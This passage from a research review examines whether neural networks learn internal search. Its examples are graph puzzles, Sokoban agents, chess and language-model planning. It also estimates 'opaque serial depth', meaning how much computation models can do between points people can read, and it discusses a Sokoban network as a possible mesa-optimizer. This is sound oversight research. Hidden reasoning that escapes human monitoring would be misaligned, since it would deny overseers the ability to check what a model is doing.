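An argument from Bachmann and Nagarajan shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a problem takes five steps, each with 10 possible operations, and one wrong operation ruins the answer. If only one operation is right at each step, finding the right combination by trial and error could take 100,000 (10^5) attempts. With problems of every length available, a learner could find the operations one at a time, in about 50 attempts. These numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not work by trying combinations one by one. In the star graph, every step uses the same lookup, but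 an ordinary transformer has to learn it separately in each layer that uses it.

This explanation fits the results, but the studies differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues' network trained on 883 million examples, nearly 9,000 times as many as Xu and colleagues' small transformer, and could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Xu and colleagues' own models provide better evidence for the explanation. After training on shallower graphs, they could solve deeper ones that they could not learn to solve directly.

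### Why more layers did not help

Xu and colleagues tried giving the small transformer 16 and 32 layers instead of 8, and neither version learned four-step graphs. The extra layers should have helped if the model had lacked serial depth. Wider layers and more attention heads did not help either, and the largest increases made some three-step graphs harder to learn.

Eight layers are more than enough in principle, since Ma and Sojoudi's construction can look 33 moves ahead with that many if the layers are wide enough. Extra layers allow longer computations, but they add no training signal before the whole computation works.

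Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the original eight-layer transformer could do more than it had learned from direct training. They first taught it to write the whole route back from the target, then removed the written nodes one at a time, retraining at each stage, until only the answer remained. With two branches, the model then solved six-step graphs perfectly in one pass, twice the depth it had reached before, but with three or more branches it still failed beyond three steps. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, likewise found that one pass could handle at least five times as many steps when training included a signal for each step.

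The three-step and five-step ceilings are therefore mainly limits on what this kind of training finds, and they are weak evidence about which program is best on the machine.

### What the successful networks compute

To see how the small transformer solved its graphs, Xu and colleagues measured what share of the final position's attention to connections went to those on the correct route. If attention were spread evenly across k branches, the share would be 1/k. It was close to 1/k in every case where the model failed, and well above 1/k when the model succeeded with three or more branches. With four or five branches, the lower layers attended to the target and higher layers to nodes progressively nearer the source, which is consistent with the network tracing the route backward.

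With two branches, the share was about half whether or not the model succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network can follow one branch and, if the target isn't there, pick the other. Attention weights show only where a layer gets its information, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that alters the network would be.

The larger models' mistakes support the same conclusion. When graphs were too deep for Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of its wrong answers were on the correct branch but too close to the target. It seems to have traced the route back and stopped too early. More capable models made a smaller share of their errors this way, perhaps because they had learned several strategies.

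Saparov and colleagues found something closer to search. Much like Ma and Sojoudi's construction, their network merges sets of reachable nodes at each layer, for many nodes in parallel. It then picks a next node that leads to the goal. They identified this method by changing individual attention weights and inputs and tracking the effects through the layers. The merging was less efficient than it could have been, probably because the network had more layers than it needed.

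So the two kinds of training may have produced different programs, a single backward trace for star graphs and a parallel search for Saparov and colleagues' graphs. Tracing back is easy in a star graph because only one route leads back from the target. In Saparov and colleagues' graphs, a node can have several incoming connections, so a program that traces back may have to follow more than one.

### Writing the steps out

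Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the route back from the target, one node at a time, ending with the answer. The Qwen models solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. The small transformer had an average skill of 0.78 on those graphs and failed completely when there were ten branches.

Written reasoning changes the machine, because each forward pass needs to look up only one connection and the model can run as many passes as there are steps. It also changes the training signal, since the model learns from every node it writes. The gain from five steps to 20 cannot be attributed entirely to the change of machine, because a single pass can also go much deeper with better training.

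Written steps don't make every search easy to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to predict the next move of a depth-first search from the graph and the list of nodes visited so far. The models could learn this at every graph size tested, but the task got harder as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better. A depth-first search has to deal with visited nodes and dead ends, unlike tracing a route back through a star graph.

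What the model writes also matters. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of the same four-layer transformer to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. One version answered directly, one wrote out a proof first, and one read six identical "pause" tokens before answering. The other two used six steps of latent feedback instead of text. One of these could still read the problem when it answered, while the other had only the six internal states.

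All five versions trained on problems with shortest routes of 3 to 6 steps. Most did well on new problems of that length, though the direct version was less reliable. On routes of 7 to 12 steps, the two with latent feedback did best and the one that wrote proofs did worst.

The written proofs contained only the shortest route, with no record of a search. The model therefore had to choose the first step before it had written anything that could help, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's forward paths. Cheng and Zhang found that it relied on a local cue and tended to choose nodes with few incoming and many outgoing connections. When they changed these connections but kept the correct route the same, the model's choices changed.

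The version that answered using only its internal states seemed to search outward from the starting node, covering more than one connection per step. Cheng and Zhang changed a connection at a chosen distance from the start, then copied an internal state from the network's run on the changed problem into its run on the original. Copying an early state could switch the answer if the changed connection was near the start, but only a later state could if it was far away. The loop gave this small network a way to search that it could reuse, and the network learned to use it without seeing any written-out searches.

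### Training on written search

A model that learns to write only a finished solution has to do any searching before the first token or between tokens. Several projects have instead trained models on records of a search, including its dead ends.

In an early example, Lehnert and colleagues (2024) trained Searchformer on records of A* solving mazes. Each record listed the states examined, the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining, followed by the route. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on search records did much better than models trained on routes alone at every level of training compute. In small mazes, a model trained only on routes could match the smaller models trained on search, but the gap widened as the mazes grew.

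Both kinds of model run on the same machine, a token loop. The comparison shows that training on search can produce a better program for that machine, at least when the model may write many more tokens. Xiang and colleagues point out that the record of an A* search can grow exponentially with the length of the route.

Stream of Search, by Gandhi and colleagues (2024), applied the idea to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, using a model with 250 million weights. When Xiang and colleagues tested this approach, the success rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tokens doubled. Their tests varied the token budget, so they do not show how the model would compare with one trained on solutions alone.

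Xiang and colleagues also describe a more direct comparison by Ye and colleagues (2024), who inserted wrong steps into worked mathematics solutions, following each with a signal to go back and then the correct step. A model with 124 million weights scored 94% on hard problems when trained with errors inserted at a rate of 50%, compared with 78% when trained only on correct solutions.

The gains were much smaller when Xiang and colleagues tried a related method on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on sequences of up to seven wrong solutions followed by a correct one. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 2.45 on the easiest level and 5.84 on the hardest. But its best version was only 2% better than the original, and ordinary training on solutions made the model worse. Xiang and colleagues attribute the small gain to limited training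 data and a mismatch with the model's earlier training.

In *Planning with Transformers* (July 2026), Futuhi and Sturtevant change the machine as well, putting a small transformer in a loop with an external memory. At each step, the transformer reads one instruction, writes new instructions and any actions to the memory, and indicates which instruction to read next. They argue that a growing record of past steps distracts a model, and they prove under simplifying assumptions that its error rate eventually approaches that of a random guess. If the model is given only what it needs for the current step, its error rate per step stays constant.

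The system rearranged stacks of up to 40 blocks and sorted stacks of up to 40 pancakes without failing in the main tests, which used new arrangements of the sizes it had trained on. With its memory organized as a stack, it also solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. But it followed fixed recipes for these tasks, such as putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stack, so it did no search.

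Futuhi and Sturtevant tested search in mazes. A transformer listed the possible next moves at each point, and a stack stored the places to return to. This system completed 449 of 450 depth-first searches in mazes it had not seen. The transformer performs only part of the search, since the fixed memory and its rules perform the rest.

The comparison model, Qwen3.5-9B, was about 778 times as large as the small transformer. It failed every maze search, with or without written reasoning. However, it had only instructions and at most one example, while the small transformer had been trained on the task. The experiment did not include a transformer trained on maze solutions alone, so it cannot show how much of the system's success came from learning to search.

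A written search may also fail to guide the final choice. Chen, Li and Cakir (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, reconstructed the lines of play that language models wrote down during games of four-in-a-row. The models wrote out deep lines, but their moves did not reflect them, and their performance depended more on the number of options searched than on the depth of the search. In people, depth mattered most.

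### From puzzle scores to the best program

Cheng and Zhang's experiment comes closest to changing only the machine, since all five versions had the same layers and the same problems. But the version that wrote proofs also had extra training targets. Experiments like this can show that training finds different programs on different machines, but not that any of those programs is bounded-optimal. For Xu and colleagues to count a depth as learned, the model need only beat chance for at least one number of branches.

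The puzzles also leave out most of what makes heuristics useful. Xu and colleagues deliberately removed local cues so that anything less than the full computation would score no better than guessing. In most task environments, partial rules do better than guessing. Cheng and Zhang found that cues are hard to remove completely even in artificial puzzles.

Performance also depends on the type of graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned to tell almost perfectly whether two points in a grid were connected, but did not generalize on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests this is because a network can represent the points of a grid by a few coordinates and infer connections from those. If so, it can solve the grid task by comparing coordinates, without searching.

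Saparov and colleagues' random graphs show how the best program could depend on the mix of problems. Most of these graphs required looking only one or two steps ahead, and deeper problems were exponentially rarer. A model trained on them did badly on problems that required looking five steps ahead. But if the test problems come in the same proportions, those failures barely lower its average score, so a program that searches deeper would score only slightly higher.

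The penalty for each token could change the answer again. Xu and colleagues' small transformer solved three-step graphs with up to five branches perfectly, with or without writing out the route, so any penalty makes the direct answer better. On a 20-step graph with five branches, a guess is right 20% of the time, while writing out the route takes 19 extra tokens and is almost always right. Writing therefore beats guessing if the penalty per extra token is less than about 0.04 of the value of a correct answer. But if some setting of the weights can solve the graph in one pass, as Saparov and colleagues' results make plausible, a direct answer would be best at any penalty above zero.

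## Evidence of search inside game-playing and language networks

A score rarely shows how a network found its answers, so researchers also examine the numbers the network computes along the way. One method is to train a probe, a small statistical model that reads a fact, such as which way a box will move next, from the network's internal state. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that fact, so researchers also change the internal state and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

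### Recurrent networks that play Sokoban

The best-studied case is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained it by trial and error, rewarding it for pushing boxes onto targets. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no planning routine. Each layer keeps a separate memory for every square of the board, and the layers run several times before each move.

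They trained other networks on the same levels, including three whose structure imitates a planning method:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a memory for each square | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, not recurrent) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network (not recurrent) | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates future moves) | 21% | 84% |
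| Recurrent, without a memory for each square | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (structured like a search tree) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network (structured like a standard planning algorithm) | 12% | 56% |

The designs with planning built in scored lower than ordinary networks that had neither planning nor recurrence. Recurrence alone does not explain the top score either, since the recurrent network without a memory for each square solved only 74%. The networks also differed in size and in computation per move, so the table does not isolate the effect of recurrence.

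Guez and colleagues came closer to one by fixing the computation at nine layers' worth per move and varying how they divided it. Nine separate layers run once learned more slowly than three layers run three times, but finished about level. On a harder set of levels they finished ahead, with 94% to 91.5%. One layer run nine times did worse. If reusing weights makes a search easier to learn, as the argument about looped networks implies, the benefit here was faster learning and not a better final program. (All three versions still carry their memory from one move to the next.)

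The researchers also made trained networks wait up to 10 steps before their first move, and success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. They took this, along with the networks' ability to learn from few levels and solve new ones, as a sign of planning. But this evidence is all behavioural, and heuristics that settle gradually on an answer might produce the same behaviour.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network of this kind to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. They scored the probes with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A probe given the middle layer's memory for a patch of nine squares scored 0.93 to 0.94 on each of the four directions. The same kind of probe scored only 0.40 to 0.42 when given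 just the contents of those squares. The network had therefore computed much that is not visible on that part of the board.

The network's plan resembles arrows on a map more than a list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the move the network would make a given number of steps later, and probes that used its internal state did only slightly better than probes that used the board.

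To test whether the arrows matter, they built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the network's memory to mark the squares on the short route as "never used" and to make the arrow on the first square of the long route point along that route. When the edits concerned the player's route, the network took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. For a box's route, the range was 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar strength worked in about a third of cases at most.

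Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test in 2024, on difficult standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction changed the box's movement 49% of the time on average. The success rate was 82.5% when they required only that at least one of the three other directions work without getting the box stuck. Editing the player's planned direction worked far less often, 7% and 21% by the same two measures. So the plan is mainly about boxes, and the player's path follows from it. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

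The plan also grows longer and more accurate while the network waits, which helps explain why waiting raises its score. Even when it isn't made to wait, the network often delays by walking in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles. When they made the network wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.

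Each of those steps slightly reduces the network's reward, so the trained program gives up reward for computation, much as in Russell and Subramanian's case of a fixed penalty per unit of time. Taufeeque and colleagues then retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that had a smaller penalty than moving. As they reduced that penalty, the network stood still more and paced less, while the total time it spent doing either stayed roughly the same.

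### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

None of this shows that the network compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2024 that it does not. They based this on two findings: they found no signal that rated competing plans, and the waiting time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions A* had to examine to solve it.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read much of the mechanism directly from the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number means something like "a box on this square will go right". Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels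 cut it by 41.3%.

The network first marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the targets and the player. Its weights then extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights that continue in a straight line are larger than those that turn a corner, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that keep paths out. The weights that extend paths also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked path, erasing it and leaving room for an alternative.

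Sometimes two paths lead a box away from the same square in different directions. Each direction then suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. The researchers showed this with a box that could reach its target equally well by going right and then down or down and then right. Both routes first appeared in the network's memory with nearly equal strength, but within two steps one had eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

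This meets the definition of search, which allows partial plans and rough evaluations. The network generates more than one route, represents them at the same time, gives them strengths that depend on whether they are blocked, and keeps one. It is towards the low end of the scale, though, because the competition that Taufeeque and colleagues describe is between a few routes for one box. Their account of the mechanism does not include a larger search that compares whole solutions pushing the boxes in different orders.

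The network's evaluation of paths is also crude. Every step reduces the reward in training, but a path's strength does not fall with its length. The network usually chooses a shorter path because its two ends meet sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer because it has an internal planning process and a learned measure of value that differs slightly from the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues had no examples of mesa-optimizers in 2019, so this would be an important one. The strength of this example depends on what counts as an objective. The network has no separate component that scores outcomes, and its preferences are spread across the same weights that construct its paths. Anyone who expects a mesa-optimizer to have a goal it could pursue by quite different means won't find one here.

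The account of the mechanism is well supported. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four more networks that they trained from different starting points. They also used this account to improve the network. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a level on a 40 by 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

With its original weights, the network in the 2024 study solved simple but long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, however long it ran. A recurrent machine can run for any number of steps, but this program stopped benefiting from additional ones.

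### The same puzzle at fixed depth

Sokoban also offers the best comparison between machines, because two groups trained ResNets on it in the same way as the recurrent networks. A ResNet passes each board through a fixed stack of layers and keeps no state between moves.

Bush and colleagues used a ResNet with a fixed but large depth. Its 24 blocks have two main layers each, giving 48 such layers for each move, compared with nine for the recurrent network. Probes for the boxes' movements became more accurate up to about the 10th block, and probes for the player's movements up to about the 16th. The network may first compute where the boxes should go and then how the player can get them there.

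In one level, the plan in the early blocks was to push two boxes to the same target, and later blocks changed it to send one of them elsewhere. Bush and colleagues see a resemblance to the recurrent network's method, in which paths grow from both ends and change when they fail. Editing the plan changed the ResNet's behaviour too, most reliably when the edit was made in the first block. Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary. The evidence that the ResNet revises its plans comes from inspecting a few levels, and in two of the four they illustrate, the network had not found a working plan by the 10th block.

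Taufeeque and colleagues trained a smaller, nine-block ResNet and also found a plan that improves through the early and middle layers. The plan does not improve from one move to the next, because the network starts from scratch on each move. The ResNet had more than twice as many weights as the recurrent network, but after 2 billion training steps it solved 97.9% of ordinary levels, compared with 99.3% for the recurrent network. The gap was much wider on medium-difficulty levels, where the ResNet solved 59.4% and the recurrent network 76.6%.

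A fixed-depth network can plan many moves ahead in Sokoban, and it may search. But it has to fit the whole computation into one pass. This disadvantage matters little on easy levels and more on hard ones, where the recurrent network can keep working on its plan while it moves. However, the scores are those of trained networks, and the ResNet's score was still rising. It had solved only 50% of the medium levels at 1 billion steps. Better weights might close some of the gap.

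### Chess in a single pass

The main evidence in chess comes from *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network* (Jenner et al., 2024), which found that a Leela network represents future moves and that these representations influence its current move. Bush and colleagues point out that this finding is narrower than planning, because the study did not investigate whether the network forms and evaluates plans more generally.

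A network could represent a future move without having compared it with alternatives. A strong human player who sees a familiar mating pattern knows the next few moves at once. A network might also recognize the pattern, represent the moves that usually complete it and play the first one. That would be a stored plan, like a line in an opening book, but adapted to the position. Evidence of search would have to show that the network also considered a second line and rejected it.

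Strong play also doesn't show whether a network searches internally. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a transformer that learned to play strong chess by imitating a chess engine's evaluations of moves. Each evaluation summarizes a large search, but the network is trained only on the resulting number. It could learn to follow some of the engine's lines of play inside its layers, or to recognize which features of a position go with high evaluations. Both methods would have the same training loss if they predicted the same numbers.

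Guez and colleagues discuss this case, a network trained to emulate a planning process almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition of planning should exclude it. They prefer to judge planning by behaviour, and by that standard the network would count as planning. But whether a network searches internally has to be judged by its mechanism.

One result suggests an upper limit on how much search the Leela network in *Amortized Planning* does internally. Adding an external tree search raised the network's rating by 566 points, and the gain should have been much smaller if its layers already searched as thoroughly. The result is still compatible with a smaller internal search, perhaps over a few forcing lines.

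### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for later tokens. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nainani, Watts and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it on another model in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025).

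Claude had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude wrote any of the second line, its internal state represented both "rabbit" and "habit". Claude normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

This is the closest thing to search in the language-model studies discussed here, because two candidate words are present and the model chooses one. The experiment doesn't show whether the model evaluated the candidates before choosing. It might have tried out how a line would run towards each word, or "rabbit" might have been more strongly associated with a carrot. The experiment does show that the chosen word shapes the line, which is enough to count as a very short plan.

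Nainani and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They count a feature as planning for a later word if it favours that word and if weakening it early on changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and stops the later word from appearing. If weakening the feature makes a difference only immediately before the later word, they call it improvisation.

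Given the same rhyme, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme works, but no feature passed the test. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined to select it. Gemma and Claude are both language models that write in a token loop, so their different methods must come from something other than the basic type of machine, such as size or training.

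Gemma did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which in Python requires a "1" near the end of the line. A feature for that "1" was already active just before the model wrote a comma much earlier in the line. Weakening the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 tasks that the model could solve and found that it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

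They also tested the version of Gemma that hadn't had its final training to follow instructions. It reliably solved the tasks that the finished model had handled by improvising, but did worse on those that involved planning. It still planned, but less effectively, so the final training seems to have improved an existing ability.

The test detects only plans for a particular token, and the researchers excluded cases where that token already appears in the prompt. It also doesn't check for rejected alternatives, so a positive result is evidence of a plan but not of a search.

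### How far ahead the internal state reaches

A model might instead have a looser plan for a whole paragraph. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They copied its internal state at the break between two paragraphs into a version of the model with no other context, then let that version write.

They scored the result by its similarity to the real next paragraph. It scored 0.43, and a second method, which used a separate decoder to translate the internal state into text, scored 0.55. For comparison, text the model wrote with no information scored 0.20, and text it wrote after seeing the real paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. The internal state at the break therefore holds roughly as much information about the next paragraph as that paragraph's first five tokens do. This information is mostly about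 the subject, with few details.

Gemma 2 9B's internal states contain little information about even the subject of the next paragraph until the model reaches the paragraph break. When Pochinkov and colleagues copied internal states from just before the break, the resulting text had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph. Copying states from the break itself raised the similarity to 0.48.

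Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked the same question about written reasoning. They trained probes on two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model they had trained to reason on the study's 12 tasks. In one task, the model must say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. It works through the list in writing, keeping count, and the researchers test whether the probe can predict the final answer at each point.

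With one digit left to count, the probe on the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. Once the model had counted the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. The results for Qwen3-32B were almost the same. Before the last digit, the model already had the running count, but there was no sign that it had looked ahead even one digit.

A second task asks whether two points in a graph lie on the same loop. The probes could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. For each of the next two tokens, the probes' top five guesses included the correct one more than half the time. They did worse further ahead, except where the reasoning followed a regular format. These results make a detailed plan of the whole argument unlikely, but they don't rule out longer plans, because probes can miss information that a model stores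 in an unexpected form.

On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few reasoning tokens. But these early predictions were right less often than the model was when it answered without written reasoning, so they probably reflect an initial guess rather than a finished calculation.

Xu, Yu and colleagues used the first impressions to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its reasoning. If the probe was confident after five tokens, the model answered immediately. It skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of those in a general-knowledge test and none of the odd-or-even problems, and overall accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. A bounded-optimal program might contain a crude rule like this for when to compute more, if using tokens lowers its score.

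The short horizon also makes sense for a machine that can write. A model that is about to count the remaining digits in its written output gains nothing from counting them in its layers first. The models did little better than chance when they had to answer such problems directly, so they relied on the written steps to solve them. Any search in these tasks would have to take place mostly in the text.

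### Recurrence, depth and the choice of task

In the Sokoban experiments, which keep the task and the training method constant, both recurrent and fixed-depth networks form long plans that control their behaviour. These results don't support a sharp division between recurrent networks that search and fixed-depth networks that only look a few steps ahead. Recurrence clearly adds the chance to keep improving a plan after the first move. The evidence of competing routes is much stronger for the recurrent network, but researchers have analysed only that network's weights in such detail.

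Changing the task while keeping the type of network can matter just as much. Bush and colleagues trained the same recurrent design on a small version of Pac-Man and found little evidence of a plan covering the rest of the game. The probes worked only when they predicted which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. A longer plan would probably help little in Pac-Man because the ghosts chasing the player keep moving, whereas nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player pushes it.

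Comparisons between games and language are weaker still. A 50-step plan in a puzzle and a plan for one word 6 tokens away are not on the same scale. The Sokoban networks learned from rewards for solving puzzles, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, where they can usually recover from an awkward word. Either difference could produce longer plans in Sokoban even if recurrence contributed nothing.

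These studies also provide little evidence about which program is best, since they examine only what training found. Guez and colleagues come closer by comparing two systems on the hardest Sokoban levels. Their nine-layer recurrent network solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of testing, while a much smaller recurrent network guiding an outside tree search solved 94% but took 10 hours. The first system might well be the better choice if testing is limited to 48 minutes, but the second is better if 10 hours are available, unless the first could also make good use of the extra time.

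## How much serial work current models can do without reasoning tokens

Nobody has yet traced how a large language model works in as much detail as researchers have traced the Sokoban network. The evidence for large models is cruder. Researchers can calculate how many serial steps a model can perform at most between one written token and the next, and they can test how hard a question it can answer correctly without writing reasoning tokens.

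### Counting the steps

Opaque serial depth, the measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in March 2026, counts operations on at most two numbers at a time. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because pairs of numbers can be added simultaneously, then pairs of the resulting sums, and so on. A sum of a million numbers would take 20 steps. Doubling n adds one step, so doubling the width of both hidden layers in their toy network would raise its depth only from 9 to 11.

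Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a real network, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, including the network's own layout. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out these bounds by hand for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. T is the length of the text in tokens.

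| Model | Upper bound | Bound at the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text hardly matters, since doubling it adds 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

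These bounds are loose. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 steps for the 1B model, less than half the figure in the table. They count any function of two 32-bit values as one step, which lets them merge a multiplication with the addition that follows it and pack two 16-bit numbers into one value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote software to count the steps automatically, which gives 5,728. Depth figures therefore mean little unless they are compared with others calculated the same way. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

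The Redwood calculation also counts the steps in each part of the model. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each layer takes 73 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and each layer takes 79. Choosing the output token takes another 32. Most of these steps add up long lists of numbers.

A depth of 1,954 therefore allows far fewer than 1,954 steps of reasoning. If a layer looks up one connection in a graph, that uses all 73 or 79 of the layer's steps. A program that follows a route one connection per layer can follow at most 26. To go further, it would need a technique like the doubling method for searching graphs.

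### Why depth has grown slowly

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the internal state, S is the length of the text, and the logarithms are rounded up. Take an invented model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens. Its depth is 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the width adds 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers adds 8,900.

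Depth also closely follows the number of layers in the open-weight models that Sheffield and colleagues examined. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, so doubling the depth takes 16 times as many of these weights. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between model size and data in the usual way, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

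Two recent Chinese models have more depth per layer than the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each layer twice runs an operation that repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers. Each run takes about 100 serial steps, for a total of about 12,200. The operation involves no learned weights and could not contribute to a plan, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 passes a state from token to token in some of its layers. Sheffield and colleagues think this extra depth could matter, though less than the same depth in ordinary layers.

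### Recurrence and latent reasoning

The growth is much faster if a model can pass its internal state forward without turning it into text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give growth rates for several architectures. The numbers below come from applying these rates to a hypothetical network with 50 layers and a width of 4,096, ignoring constant factors and treating nearly all the tokens as reasoning steps.

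| Architecture | Opaque depth grows with | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log d) | 1,300 | 1,350 |
| Recurrent layers | (L + T) × log d | 120,600 | 240,600 |
| Latent reasoning, where the top state replaces the token | L × T × (log T + log d) | 13 million | 27 million |

If a model also keeps internal states from one conversation to the next, no formula in L, T and d limits its opaque depth, because each stored state may build on earlier ones.

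The second row is only an upper bound, and some recurrent designs fall far below it. Mamba, for example, normally runs one token at a time and updates a hidden state as it goes, but the same function can be computed in parallel with a depth only moderately greater than a transformer's. The definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit, so Mamba's serial depth is the lower, parallel figure, even when the model is run step by step.

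Looped transformers also vary widely in depth. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 separate layers, which is ordinary, but running them 50 times would give a greater depth than any standard model has. In one proposed variant, the rounds of the loop also share their stored states for earlier tokens, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

### DiffusionGemma and the meaning of "readable"

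Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much the figure can depend on a judgement about what people can read. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position that blends the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate the model's opaque depth, the length of its longest opaque chain of steps, in two ways. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, the chain runs through all 48 revisions and has up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the 21,235 steps of the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If people can read it, the chain ends after one revision and has up to 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the first ratio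 is typically nearer 10.

To find out which figure is right, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position or only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. They then examined the tokens that passed the 3% threshold in answers to 800 user prompts. Most were the same as the final token at that position, similar to it, or the same as a token that ended up nearby. This supports the lower figure for this model, although Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make such vectors much harder to read.

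Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a model with high opaque depth. They want a rule that developers can apply before training, and the model could not have learned to use blended tokens by imitating human text. They also doubt that methods for reading internal states will work as well on larger models.

The machine can compute the same things under both figures. DiffusionGemma may even take fewer serial steps in total than Gemma 4 to write the same text, since it writes a 256-token block in at most 48 forward passes and Gemma 4 would need 256. Total depth limits which programs the machine can run, and therefore which could be best, while opaque depth limits how much of a search could take place between points where someone could read it.

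The Gemma 4 model with a bound of 21,235 steps uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights per token, while the 31-billion-weight version uses all of its weights and has a bound of 13,750. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that models that use only some of their weights for each token probably have less depth than models that use them all, but these bounds are in the opposite order. Both figures are upper bounds from software, so the true order could be different.

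### What latent feedback adds

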